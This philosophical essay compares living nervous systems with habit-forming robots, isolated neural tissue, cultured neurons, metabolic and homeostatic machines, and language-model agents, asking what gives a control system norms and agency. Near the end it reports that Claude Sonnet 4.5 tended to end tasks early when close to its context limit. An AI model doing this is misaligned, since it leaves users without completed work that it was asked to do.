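Egbert and Barandiaran's model uses the robot's sensorimotor state, meaning the current values of all its sensors and motors, and has no target range. A robot with one sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional space of such states, and its behaviour traces a path through that space.

The controller keeps records, called nodes, of the paths the robot has taken:

1. When the robot is in a state that few records cover, the controller makes a new one. It stores the state and how the sensors and motors were changing at that moment.
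2. When the robot comes near a recorded state again, the record pushes the motors to change as they did before. It also pulls them back towards the recorded state, which corrects small deviations.
3. Every record steadily loses weight, and gains weight when the robot is close to the state it stores.

The rule for the weight w is:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

The closeness d is 1 when the robot is exactly in the recorded state and falls rapidly towards 0 as the robot moves away. A record loses one unit of weight per unit of time when the robot is far from that state and gains nine when the robot is exactly in it. The robot has to spend about a tenth of its time in that state, or longer nearby, to keep the record's weight from falling. A new record has a weight of 0 and an influence of 1. After 1,000 units of time without a visit, its influence drops to about 0.15.

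In the simplest experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran moved a robot back and forth on one side of a light for 20 time units, then let the controller take over. The robot continued at about the same speed and distance from the light. When they put it back at its starting point, it quickly returned to the same oscillation. They also trained a two-wheeled robot to approach a light directly, approach it with a wiggle or avoid it. The behaviour lasted longer than the original records could have stayed effective without reinforcement, so it must have been maintaining the records it depended on.

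Another robot had no training, and its controller began with 5,000 records from random walks through the space of states. It still settled into repeated patterns that depended on its body and surroundings. The random records stood in for whatever gets habits started in an animal, such as reflexes or help from parents. Egbert and Barandiaran also set the robot's body, the rate of forgetting, the reward for repetition and how records control the motors, but they didn't specify which habits would form.

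The equations show that forgetting was weaker in this model than the comparison with a path suggests, because the motors follow a weighted average of the nearby records. Suppose a fresh record with an influence of 1 pushes a motor's speed up by 0.2, while an equally close, faded record with an influence of 0.15 pushes it down by 0.2. Leaving out the pull towards recorded states, the average is (0.2 − 0.03) / 1.15, or about +0.15, so the motor speeds up. If the faded record is alone, however, the average is −0.03 / 0.15, or −0.2, so the record has its full effect despite having faded. An old habit could therefore give way to a newer one, but it would hardly disappear if no newer habit replaced it.

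In a later version, described in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), a record loses all influence when its weight reaches zero, and a robot in an unfamiliar state moves at random. A habit can therefore be lost even if no other replaces it. The study simulated ten robots that could see a moving source of light and ten that could hear it, as a pitch that changed when they approached or moved away. Some soon settled permanently into a single pattern. Others formed several, and in the seeing robot analysed in detail, some patterns disappeared for a time and then returned. Habits based on the same sense resembled each other more than habits based on different senses, although the controllers were identical. The robots analysed were chosen because their habits were varied, so they don't show what is typical.

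Others have tried to extend the approach beyond a single robot or to base it on a more general theory. *Towards modelling social habits* (Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues, 2019) applies it to habits that form between agents. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes to describe sensorimotor autonomy with the free energy principle, a mathematical theory on which organisms act to stay in the states they expect. But two pendulums that hang from the same beam and fall into step also minimize free energy, so the principle alone can't distinguish agents from other systems. The paper argues that systems which choose actions by their expected consequences come closer to being agents, but it leaves building a full model to future work.

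### Is a habit at risk?

A cell falls apart when it stops working, but when a smoker gives up cigarettes, only a pattern of behaviour disappears. The neurons that supported the habit survive and take part in other activities. A critic could therefore say that habits are not precarious in the way that gives a cell its norms, or that they are precarious only because they depend on living tissue.

The proponents can answer with Di Paolo and Iizuka's definition, whose test is whether a process would run down without its network under otherwise identical physical conditions. A habit tends to fade when a healthy, well-fed person stops practising it, even though the body is in no danger, so the risk to the habit is different from the risk to the body. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* makes the same case for its robots. A record lasts only if the robot keeps returning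 to it, and the robot returns because of the records. The paper compares this with a cell, whose metabolism and membrane make each other possible.

This answer counters the charge that habits merely share the body's fate. A habit's need for a body to supply energy and neurons is no objection either, because a cell also needs supplies from outside. In animals, however, metabolism can also determine whether a new pattern becomes lasting at all, as when starving fruit flies shut down the pathways for long-term memory.

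A different problem for the robots is that their habits fade only because the program subtracts one unit of weight at every step of simulated time. If the programmer deleted that term, old paths would remain without any repetition, and the robot's habits would no longer be precarious. Nobody could do the same for a cell, because the chemistry that lets proteins work also breaks them down. The decay rate δ in the three-equation model represents a property of the cell's material, whereas the simulation's decay rate is only a setting. This shows that a simulation of precariousness need not be precarious itself, but not that habits can't be precarious. Di Paolo and Iizuka similarly say that a model of autonomy need not be an instance of it. A robot whose memory was made of a material that physically decayed without use would escape this objection.

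Behaviour that maintains itself would still repair less of itself than a cell does. A cell also maintains its means of repair, such as ribosomes, whereas a habit strengthens its own records but doesn't rebuild the mechanism that strengthens them. A single habit seems more like a candle flame or a path across a field. People keep the path in existence by walking on it, and they walk on it because it is there, but few would say that a week without walkers is bad for the path. Mossio and colleagues require self-maintenance to be divided among distinct parts, which would rule out the path and perhaps a lone habit as well.

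Barandiaran and Moreno's web of patterns could meet that requirement, because each pattern would help to sustain others. The habit models support such a web less than they support single habits. The argument for self-maintenance in the 2022 robots is that a habit creates records which then sustain that same habit, and several habits in one robot could coexist without needing each other. A direct test would be to prevent one habit, keeping the body and surroundings the same, and see whether others fail. If the rest carried on as before, the robot would have a collection of habits rather than an identity made of them.

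The web of habits also matters for whose norms these would be. If every habit had its own standard, a smoker trying to quit would have at least two standards, and nothing would make either of them the smoker's. *Sensorimotor Life* refers to the coherence of the whole repertoire, which gives a reason to call a habit bad if it disrupts many others. But a habit that kills the smoker ends the whole repertoire, so an animal's behavioural norms can never be wholly independent of its body's norms.

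The proponents differ on how much of this dependence is essential. Barandiaran and Moreno's 2006 definition requires an underlying system that builds itself. Di Paolo and Iizuka call it an open question whether higher levels of identity can exist without physical self-construction. *The Problem of Meaning* takes a more optimistic view, treating self-sustaining habits as a way to give artificial agents values and goals without building a metabolism. The simulations make this last position conceivable but can't establish it as long as the programmer decides whether anything in them decays.

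## Test cases: neural tissue without a body, machines with needs

Living neurons are precarious whatever a programmer decides, unlike the habits of a simulated robot. Surgeons and experimenters have separated neural tissue from the rest of the body in several ways, each of which removes something different. Engineers, meanwhile, have given machines needs. These cases help show which parts of a living base a control layer depends on, and for what.

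### Two losses and two metabolisms

A nervous system without a body could lack the organism's metabolism or its sensorimotor loop. Metabolism here means the joint work of digestion, breathing, circulation and hormones that builds the brain and keeps it supplied. In the sensorimotor loop, an animal's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movement. The two are separable. For example, a completely paralysed person has lost much of the loop but still has a working metabolism.

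Neurons also have a metabolism of their own. A neuron needs glucose and oxygen from outside, but it assembles its own proteins, replaces worn-out channels and runs its own pumps. This metabolism continues for as long as the neuron lives, whether in an animal or in a dish. A brain's constitutive base therefore has a cellular part and an organismal part. Neurons in a dish have lost only the organismal part, whereas a computer chip never had either.

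In the three-equation model, the upkeep term P(x) would become P(c, y), where c is the state of the neurons' own chemistry and y is the state of the body or machine that supplies them. The table applies these distinctions to the cases below.

| Case | Cellular metabolism in the controller | Organism's metabolism | Sensorimotor loop | Who or what maintains the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a vat (imagined) | Yes | Replaced by the vat | Simulated or rebuilt | Its own cells, with supplies from the vat |
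| Pig brain on a pump | Partly restored | Replaced by a machine | None | Its own cells, with supplies from the machine |
| Surgically isolated human cortex | Yes | Yes | None, apart from smell in some cases | The patient's body |
| Cultured neurons playing Pong | Yes | Replaced by a nutrient medium | Yes, through electrodes | Its own cells and laboratory staff |
| Robot with a microbial fuel cell | None | None, though bacteria on board have their own | Yes | Engineers |
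| Vulnerable soft robot (proposed) | None | None | Yes | Engineers, unless it can repair itself |
| Software agent with internal variables | None | None | Usually simulated | The people who run the computer |
| Patient on life support | Yes | Yes, with help from machines | Often reduced | The patient's body, with help from machines |

### What a vat would have to do

Philosophers often imagine a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat and connects it to a computer. The computer sends the brain the signals a body would have sent, and the brain supposedly has the same experiences as before. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) worked out what equipment this would take.

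The brain would need a fluid to float in and a supply of blood or something similar. Active tissue needs more blood, so the vessels would have to respond to what nearby neurons were doing. The pump and the system that replenished oxygen, glucose, ions and proteins would have to respond as well. Much of the demand would come from activity that the brain generated by itself, so nobody could work out the right supply in advance.

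The artificial signals raise a similar problem. A device that stimulated the optic nerve would have to change the picture whenever the brain tried to move its eyes. Each burst of stimulation would also disturb the brain's chemical balance, and the life-support system would have to compensate immediately. Thompson and Cosmelli think the best solution, and probably the only one, is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it can control, even if these are synthetic. They conclude that any vat that worked would be a surrogate body. They use "body" to mean a self-sustaining system, made of any material, that controls its own sensorimotor coupling with the world.

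Their subject is consciousness, but what they say about the supply applies to control too. It fits the evidence from underfed mice, whose neurons had to adjust to keep firing as often as before. But the argument falls slightly short of its conclusion, because it shows that a vat would have to respond to the brain, not that the vat would have to sustain itself. Sensors could adjust the flow from minute to minute while a technician replaced the pump every few years. The supply would then be as responsive as a body's, but other people would build and repair the equipment.

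The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro raised a different objection, against a related argument by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. He asked why the brain wouldn't work normally if the computer reproduced the body's signals exactly. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that most of these signals are responses to the brain's own activity, which is too unpredictable for a computer to match. They leave open whether a brain could be conscious with cruder signals, and they don't show that such a brain would be unable to control anything.

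### Pig brains on a pump

The closest thing to a real vat is a machine called BrainEx. Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, used it on the brains of pigs slaughtered for food. Four hours after each pig died, they connected its brain's arteries to the machine and circulated fluid through the brain for six hours at body temperature. One part of the machine imitated the pulse, another added gases as lungs would, and a filter did some of the work of kidneys. The fluid had no blood cells. It contained haemoglobin to carry oxygen, drugs to protect the brain's cells and drugs to block neural activity.

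The brains began to use oxygen and glucose again and to give off carbon dioxide. Their blood vessels widened in response to a drug, and their supporting cells released inflammatory substances when the researchers injected a bacterial toxin. Brains that received a simpler fluid swelled and broke down, and brains without any circulation decayed. Neurons in thin slices of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired when stimulated with an electric current and received spontaneous signals from other neurons. But electrodes on the surface of the whole brains detected no global electrical activity.

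Much of the cellular metabolism had therefore returned, but the activity that makes a brain a control layer had not. In the model's terms, the machine slowed the decay of the control structure θ, but the control state n did not recover in any organized form.

A machine might still be able to support a working brain. The drugs in the fluid may have suppressed activity across the brain, and preparing the slices washed them out, which could explain why single neurons did better in the slices. Four hours without oxygen may also have done too much damage. Vrselja and colleagues did not want to restore awareness, and had anaesthetics ready in case global activity appeared. Their machine was therefore never tested on the hardest requirement on Thompson and Cosmelli's list, keeping up with the changing demands of an active brain.

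### Cortex with a blood supply and no senses

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in children, leaves cortex in nearly the opposite condition. Surgeons cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, and the rest of the brain so that seizures can't spread. The tissue stays in the skull, and a living body still feeds it through its blood vessels, but it cannot move anything and receives nothing from the senses except, in some patients, smell.

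Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, studied ten children who had this surgery. They compared scalp recordings of electrical activity from before the operation with recordings from 6 to 36 months afterwards, all made while the children were awake. One of their measures was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the strength of the activity falls off at higher frequencies. In simplified form:

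power ∝ f^β

Here f is frequency and β is the exponent. Activity at 10 cycles per second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second if β is −2, and a thousandth if β is −3. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under general anaesthesia, when slow waves dominate.

After surgery, β became more negative over the isolated cortex in all ten children. Judged against recordings from 44 children without neurological abnormalities, β over the isolated cortex was in the range of deep sleep, while activity in the other hemisphere resembled wakefulness. But the slow waves in the isolated cortex were smaller and longer than in natural sleep. It also lacked sleep spindles, brief bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain.

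Colombo and colleagues consider the result consistent with absent or reduced awareness, but are cautious because slow waves sometimes occur in conscious people. Two earlier brain-imaging studies found that isolated hemispheres keep the large-scale networks that are active at rest, and one raised the possibility of an "island of awareness". The presence of these networks is weak evidence for awareness, since they can also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and even in coma.

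A whole organism's metabolism is thus not enough to keep cortex in its waking state. The surgery removed the sensorimotor loop, but it also cut the inputs from the thalamus and brainstem that normally help keep the cortex awake. Colombo and colleagues think these deep inputs matter most, because the healthy hemisphere also lost its connections to the other side and showed no significant slowing. The diseased cortex also had slightly slower activity before the operation. The comparison therefore can't show how much the loss of the loop contributed to the slowing.

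A simulation can change the loop between a network and its surroundings while keeping everything else the same. Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016) did this in *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, using a simulated robot with a small neural network and a choice between ways of behaving. They studied metastability, the tendency of a system to settle into one pattern for a while and then move on to another, by comparing the robot in continuous interaction with its surroundings to an equivalent network on its own. Two-way interaction brought the system closer to criticality, the border between ordered and disordered activity, and produced metastable states that the isolated network did not have.

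Neither version of the network had any metabolism, so losing the loop can change how a control layer behaves even when energy supply plays no part. The network was far too simple to use for estimating how much of the slowing in the children's cortex came from losing the loop. But the result is another reason to doubt that a brain in a vat would behave as before if its senses and movements no longer affected each other.

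### Neurons that play Pong

Cultured neurons can have a loop without an organism. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells on an array of electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the video game Pong. They called the system DishBrain. It worked as follows:

1. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture in a pattern that depended on where the ball was.
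2. The computer recorded neural activity in other areas of the culture and used it to move the paddle up or down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, the whole culture received a short, regular burst of stimulation.
4. If it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues based this feedback on the free energy principle. They reasoned that if neurons tend to avoid unpredictable input, the cultures should change their activity in ways that produce more hits.

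In 399 sessions, the researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen. Rallies became longer only when living cultures received information about the ball, not when random noise moved the paddle, when the array contained no cells, or when a culture moved the paddle without information about the game. In another 486 sessions, they varied the feedback. Cultures that received information about the ball but no feedback did not improve. When a pause replaced the stimulation after hits and misses, the cultures did better than with no feedback, but their rallies did not lengthen significantly over time. The cultures also seemed to learn the game afresh in each session, with no robust improvement from day to day.

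The word "sentience" in the title caused more argument than the results did. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with thirty signatories, objected to how the paper described its findings. In their reply, *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) denied overselling the work and defended "sentience" as a technical term, which the original paper had defined as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre found the work exciting but described what the neurons did as simple circuit responses. Kagan told Scientific American that the cultures were far from being a brain and showed no signs of consciousness.

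Sentience by that definition would not give the cultures norms of their own. Suppose the experimenters swapped the feedback, so that a miss brought the regular burst and a hit brought the unpredictable stimulation. If Kagan and colleagues are right about why the cultures learn, the cultures should then learn to miss. Hitting the ball is the experimenters' standard, and the paper describes the behaviour as "externally defined".

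The culture might still have its own standard of avoiding unpredictable input. On the organizational theory, it would have one only if such input interfered with the cells' self-maintenance, which the experiments did not show. Chintaluri and Vogels propose that neurons fire partly to protect themselves from surplus energy, which suggests one way a culture's activity could matter to its cells. But the neurons would benefit from a suitable amount of firing whatever happened to the ball.

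Later work has tried to make the learning more reliable. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025) compares DishBrain cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which artificial neural networks learn by trial and error. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) used 26 cultures to steer a simulated agent around a 36-square grid, where an "odour" signal led towards "food". Over more than 4,000 hours, they tried 1,296 ways of turning the odour signal into electrical pulses. They then retested the best 64, and 12 of these consistently produced learning.

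With these settings, the cultures did better than a standard reinforcement learning program that had the same number of steps to learn from. That limit is demanding because such programs usually need a lot of practice. Some of the twelve settings, chosen from more than a thousand, may also have done well by luck, although the repeated tests make this less likely. If one setting in twenty passed the second stage by chance, about three of the 64 would have passed that way.

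Reaching the food in this task raised a score but provided no nourishment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback reinforces outcomes that are favourable "from the perspective of the designer". Their search also shows how much of the loop people had to supply. The researchers chose how to convert odour into stimulation and neural activity into movement, whereas an animal's body and senses develop together with its brain.

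The cultures don't last long either. According to *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, flat or loosely assembled cultures of human neurons stay stable for up to six months, and small balls of neurons for two to twelve weeks. Neural tissue in a living brain stays stable for decades. Cells in a dish still repair themselves, but a nutrient medium is evidently a poor replacement for everything else a body does for its neurons.

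### Robots that eat

Most robots can run out of power, and some can look for more. Whether this amounts to a metabolism depends on how they use the energy. An animal uses food to rebuild its nervous system as well as to run it, whereas a robot that drives to a charging station uses the electricity only to keep running.

Robots with microbial fuel cells seem to come closer. In these cells, bacteria digest organic matter and release electrons, which an electrode collects as a current. Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish and John Greenman built a series of these robots, called EcoBots, in Bristol in the 2000s. One ran on dead flies, and a later one could take in food and expel its waste. Montebelli, Lowe and Ziemke (2013), in *Toward Metabolic Robotics*, used simulations to study how a robot's behaviour might adapt to such a power supply. They called the combination of bacteria and robot a "biomechatronic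 symbiont".

The robot carries bacteria with a real metabolism, which its behaviour can help sustain. If the robot finds food, the bacteria grow and produce current, which lets the robot find more food. But the bacteria rebuild only themselves and don't make or repair the robot's circuits, motors or electrodes, so the controller gets electricity from a living thing without having a constitutive base of its own.

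When the food runs out, the bacteria starve, but the circuits only stop running. If someone added new bacteria a year later, the controller would probably work as before. A brain needs a supply of energy both to work and to remain a brain, whereas the robot's controller needs it only to work.

### Machines that can be harmed

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio asked whose goals an intelligent machine pursues, and proposed robots that would regulate their own condition as organisms do. The robots would have soft bodies full of sensors, so that they could be damaged and could detect the damage. Man and Damasio suggested that this design might give a robot a source of motivation and something equivalent to feelings.

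A precarious thing must keep acting to stay in existence, which is different from being easy to damage. A porcelain vase is fragile, but if left undisturbed it will last for centuries without doing anything. An undisturbed soft robot would be more like the vase than like a cell, unless its material wore out continually and the robot had to keep renewing it. Even then, renewing its skin would not renew the circuits that controlled the repair.

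Some researchers have put the needs into software instead. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward by how far an action brings internal variables towards their ideal levels. For a single variable, a simple version of their rule is:

reward = |h* − h before| − |h* − h after|

Here h is the current level and h* is the ideal one. Suppose h measures energy and h* is 50. If the agent is at 30, a meal worth 10 units brings a reward of 20 − 10 = 10. If it is at 50, the same meal brings 0 − 10 = −10. The agent therefore learns to eat when its level is low and to stop when it has had enough. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2024) combined this approach with deep reinforcement learning in *Emergence of integrated behaviors through direct optimization for homeostasis*. Their trained agents changed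 their behavior according to the state of their simulated bodies.

These agents do not rebuild or refuel the hardware that controls them. Their energy level is a number, and the computer that calculates it runs on wall power whether the number is 50 or 0. A programmer could change the ideal level to 80 and train an agent that overate by the old standard. As with Di Paolo's homeostatic robots, a designer decides what counts as a good value.

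Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to close part of this gap in *Need is All You Need*. Their artificial neural network classified images, such as handwritten digits, and its classifications could affect how its own neurons learned. Mistakes could therefore damage its ability to avoid more mistakes. These networks performed better than ordinary ones when the correct labels for the images kept changing.

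In the three-equation model, the network's behaviour changes its own control structure θ, whereas the energy level in the other agents leaves theirs unchanged. Of these machines, it comes closest to having a controller that its own behaviour puts at risk. But the network adjusts its structure without producing it, and its chips are unaffected. The risk exists only because the programmers wrote a rule that links digits to learning. To rebuild its controller as a cell does, a machine would have to make new circuits to replace worn ones, using tools that it also maintained.

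### The patient on life support

Requiring an autonomous system to look after itself is too strict a way to explain what all these cases lack, as a patient in intensive care shows. A ventilator moves air into the patient's lungs, a dialysis machine filters the blood and a tube delivers food. The patient would soon die if the machines stopped, but is still a living organism, and a ventilator failure would be bad for the patient regardless of what the hospital thought.

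Closure of constraints allows organisms to get matter and energy from outside. But a ventilator is a constraint on the flow of air, and the patient's body didn't make it. A theory that required organisms to produce every constraint they depend on would exclude this patient, along with anyone who has a pacemaker. It would also be hard to reconcile with *Buchnera*, which relies on its insect host for steady conditions.

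Requiring action on the surroundings would also be too strict. A patient who can't move or speak may still have a brain that adjusts hormones, body temperature and blood pressure. This regulation affects the organs that supply the brain, so the nervous system and the body continue to maintain each other even when most of the sensorimotor loop is gone. The isolated cortex of an epilepsy patient also gets its blood from a living body, but apparently does nothing to maintain that body.

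Under a looser criterion, a system has a constitutive base if it still produces and repairs its own parts and the control layer's activity helps it do so. The patient meets both conditions to some extent. But doctors could in principle replace the patient's organs with machines, one after another, until the patient was a brain in a vat. No single replacement seems to mark the point where the base disappears, so having a constitutive base looks like a matter of degree, at least while living cells remain.

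The robots and software agents fall outside this range because no part of their controllers maintains itself. The cultured neurons fall inside it. Laboratory staff feed them, but that can't count against them if it doesn't count against the patient. They receive the same nutrients whether they hit the ball or miss it, which is a better reason to doubt that their play has norms of its own. An experimenter could change this by giving fresh medium only to cultures that kept up long rallies. People would have designed that arrangement, as they designed the ventilator, but cells that played badly would still starve.

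## AI systems compared with a nervous system

Most AI systems in use today have no simulated hunger and no soft body to protect. Many of them depend on a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. Three kinds of system can be compared with an animal's nervous system:

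- A language model that answers prompts, as in a plain chatbot.
- An agent with tools and memory. A program called a harness runs the model in a loop, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, feeds back the results and keeps records for later.
- A robot that moves according to a learned model, often a relative of a language model that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

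Engineers call the second kind an "agent" whether or not it is one in the philosophical sense.

### Who builds and repairs the controller

An animal's metabolism builds its neurons and keeps replacing their parts for as long as the animal lives. A language model is instead produced by training, as the philosophical study *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) explains. Training starts with random parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes. An algorithm gives the network the beginning of a text, compares the predicted probabilities with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Further training uses people's ratings of the model's answers. Badly paid workers do much of the work of preparing data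 and supervising models.

Models also help make other models. DeepSeek used a large model to generate about 800,000 worked solutions, then trained smaller models on them. But the smaller models don't help maintain the large one, so this is more like reproduction than self-maintenance.

Once training ends, running the model does not change its parameters. In the three-equation model, θ stays fixed and its decay rate is close to zero. If a chip fails, technicians replace it and load a copy of the same parameters.

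An agent's software can recover from some failures without human help. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a 2026 engineering article, describes a service that runs long tasks. In an early version, the harness, the record of events and the working environment all shared one container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost, and engineers had to get unresponsive containers working again. In the later version, each part can fail separately. If the container fails, the harness passes an error message to the model. If the model's output then requests a retry, the service can create a new container from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the record and resumes from the last event.

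An AI agent's output can lead to the replacement of one of its parts, such as a software container, which looks a little like self-repair. The agent only triggers the replacement, but a gene doesn't assemble its own protein either. The difference is that the ribosomes that assemble the protein depend on the cell they help to build, while the service that creates containers would keep running without the agent. A robot has the same kind of software, plus motors and joints that wear out, and people maintain those too.

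### Energy and pattern

AI systems most resemble a nervous system in how little their energy supply determines what they do. A digital circuit treats any voltage within one range as a 1 and within another as a 0, and it restores clean values at each step, so small changes in the supply don't affect the result. A program given the same input and the same random numbers will normally produce the same output on a full battery as on a nearly empty one. Neurons are less well protected against changes in their energy supply, as the experiments on underfed mice showed.

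The amount of energy a language model uses also has little to do with what it writes. Barandiaran and Almendros use the rule of thumb that the computing needed for each token is proportional to the number of parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so reading a 1,750-token essay and writing a 250-token summary takes roughly 2,000 × 175 billion, or 350 trillion, operations, whatever the essay is about. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but by this rule they all need the same amount of computing. In a brain, by contrast, patterns in which more neurons fire use more energy.

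A language model should do very well on the predictive test that Barandiaran and Moreno proposed for neurons, because the text so far predicts the next token much better than any measurement of the power supply could. Energy use is still somewhat related to the task, since harder problems often lead a model to write more tokens.

Patterns in AI systems also select effects, as a motor neuron's spikes do. An agent's command determines whether a computer copies a file or deletes it, and the computer supplies the energy. In a robot, the battery powers the motors and the learned model determines how they turn. Patterns can also act on one another before they have any outside effect, as they do in neurons. A model can write a plan, criticize it and revise it before sending any command to a tool.

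If decoupling meant only that the energy supply leaves activity open, then, computers would be a better example of it than brains.

### Signals of need and effects on upkeep

A language model that answers prompts receives no signal comparable to hunger or leptin. When a cooling fan in the machine running it is failing, the model's answers stay the same until the machine slows down or stops.

Agents receive signals about some of their working conditions, such as the error message from a failed container. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it was close to the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. This behaviour was sometimes called "context anxiety". Like hunger, the approaching limit changed the general course of behaviour without specifying each step. But the limit threatened the task, not the model's upkeep,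 and Anthropic's engineers treated the behaviour as a fault. They changed the harness to clear the context from time to time. The behaviour was gone in the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, so the resets served no purpose.

A robot's battery gauge can be a closer equivalent of hunger. The robot can also drive to a charger or fall down the stairs, so its actions directly affect its condition. Most of what a language model does affects its upkeep only through people's decisions.

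| Feature | Language model answering prompts | Agent with tools and memory | Robot with a learned model | Animal's nervous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds and repairs it? | People and automated training | The same, though some software parts restart automatically | People and automated training | The animal's metabolism |
| Does the power supply fix its activity? | No | No | No, though a weak battery limits movement | No, though a food shortage can alter it |
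| Do patterns select effects? | Yes, through readers | Yes, through tools | Yes, through motors | Yes, through muscles and glands |
| Do signals of need reach it? | No | A few, about software and working limits | Some, such as battery level | Yes, such as hunger and pain |
| Do its actions affect its upkeep? | Only through people's decisions | Slightly, otherwise through people's decisions | Partly, through charging and damage | Yes, the animal dies if they fail |

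### Independence of hardware

A program can move to another computer and run as before. This differs from the nervous system's decoupling from metabolism, though it may seem a more complete form of it. Metabolism builds the nervous system and depends on what it does, but does not determine most of its activity. The chips that run a language model did not produce the model and do not depend on anything it does.

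Barandiaran and Almendros make this point in passing about the hardware, "whose operations are indifferent to the type of processing taking place". They add that the hardware is indifferent even to whether any processing takes place. This is slightly too strong, since heavy use heats a chip and can shorten its life. But no program keeps the chip it runs on in existence, and an unused chip will last at least as long as a busy one. An animal, by contrast, would starve if its nervous system stopped producing useful behaviour.

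From moment to moment, most neural activity also makes no difference to metabolism. The liver works the same way whether a person is thinking about chess or football, and this independence is part of what decoupling means. Over a few weeks, however, the liver depends heavily on whether the nervous system has led the person to food. A chip never comes to depend on the quality of a chatbot's answers, however long it runs, unless people connect the two.

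Software engineers also use the word "decoupling". The subtitle of Anthropic's article refers to decoupling "the brain from the hands", where the brain is the model with its harness and the hands are the containers and tools. This separation is meant to let engineers replace any part without disturbing the others. In an organism, metabolism and the nervous system each fail without the other. Hierarchical decoupling gives the nervous system freedom within that mutual dependence, whereas software decoupling removes the dependence between parts as far as possible.

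### Three conditions for agency

To ask whether an AI system is an agent, we need a definition that doesn't settle the matter by convention. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), reviewed the definitions current in robotics and AI and found that many relied on undefined ideas such as action or goal. They took the common core to be a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. From this they derived three conditions:

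1. **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings through its own activity. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them.
2. **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is a source of its interactions with the environment and doesn't merely undergo them.
3. **Normativity.** It regulates those interactions by norms that come from its own organization.

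The second condition is the hardest to make exact. It can't require the system to supply the energy, because a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it. Nor will statistical measures of influence always work. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in nearly the same way for most of the descent, but only the diver performs an action. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry in terms of control over the conditions of an interaction. In simplified notation:

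dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that shape how they affect each other. The system and the environment have the same role in the first two equations. The third breaks this symmetry because it lets the system change some of the conditions, p, at certain times. The diver's leg muscles change p when they push the diver off solid ground into free fall. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether something counts as a condition or an ordinary variable.

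Only an individual can meet the second and third conditions, so both depend on the first. But an individual can meet either of these two without the other. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets one of the kitten's norms, but the mother is the source of the interaction. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors follow no norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

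They combine these conditions to define an agent as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other and would run down in isolation. The network must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. These processes need not be metabolic and could be habits, for example. A system that only optimizes a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency in their sense. They think people usually call robots agents because an observer finds the assembled machine useful or coherent.

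An animal's body produces and maintains its nervous system, so the nervous system alone would have difficulty meeting the first condition. The agent is the whole animal, or possibly a self-sustaining web of habits that includes the animal's body and surroundings. Failing these conditions would not by itself make an AI system unlike a nervous system. The difference is that a nervous system is part of something that meets them.

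### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. The systems fail on individuality because they depend on people and tools for their existence. It is even unclear what the individual would be, since it might be the text passing through the network, the network's parameters or the hardware. They fail on normativity because people choose the error measure that drives training, and nothing about the system is at risk if it gives a bad answer.

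The judgement on asymmetry is milder. The bare model responds to a prompt and has no state of its own, so it can only react. But its output becomes part of its next input, and the tools and memory added to build an "AI agent" give the model a larger share in shaping the interaction. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that such systems are no longer purely reactive but still aren't agents. They call these systems interlocutor automata and describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks". Because it was trained on human writing, its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour but serves no purpose of the model's own.

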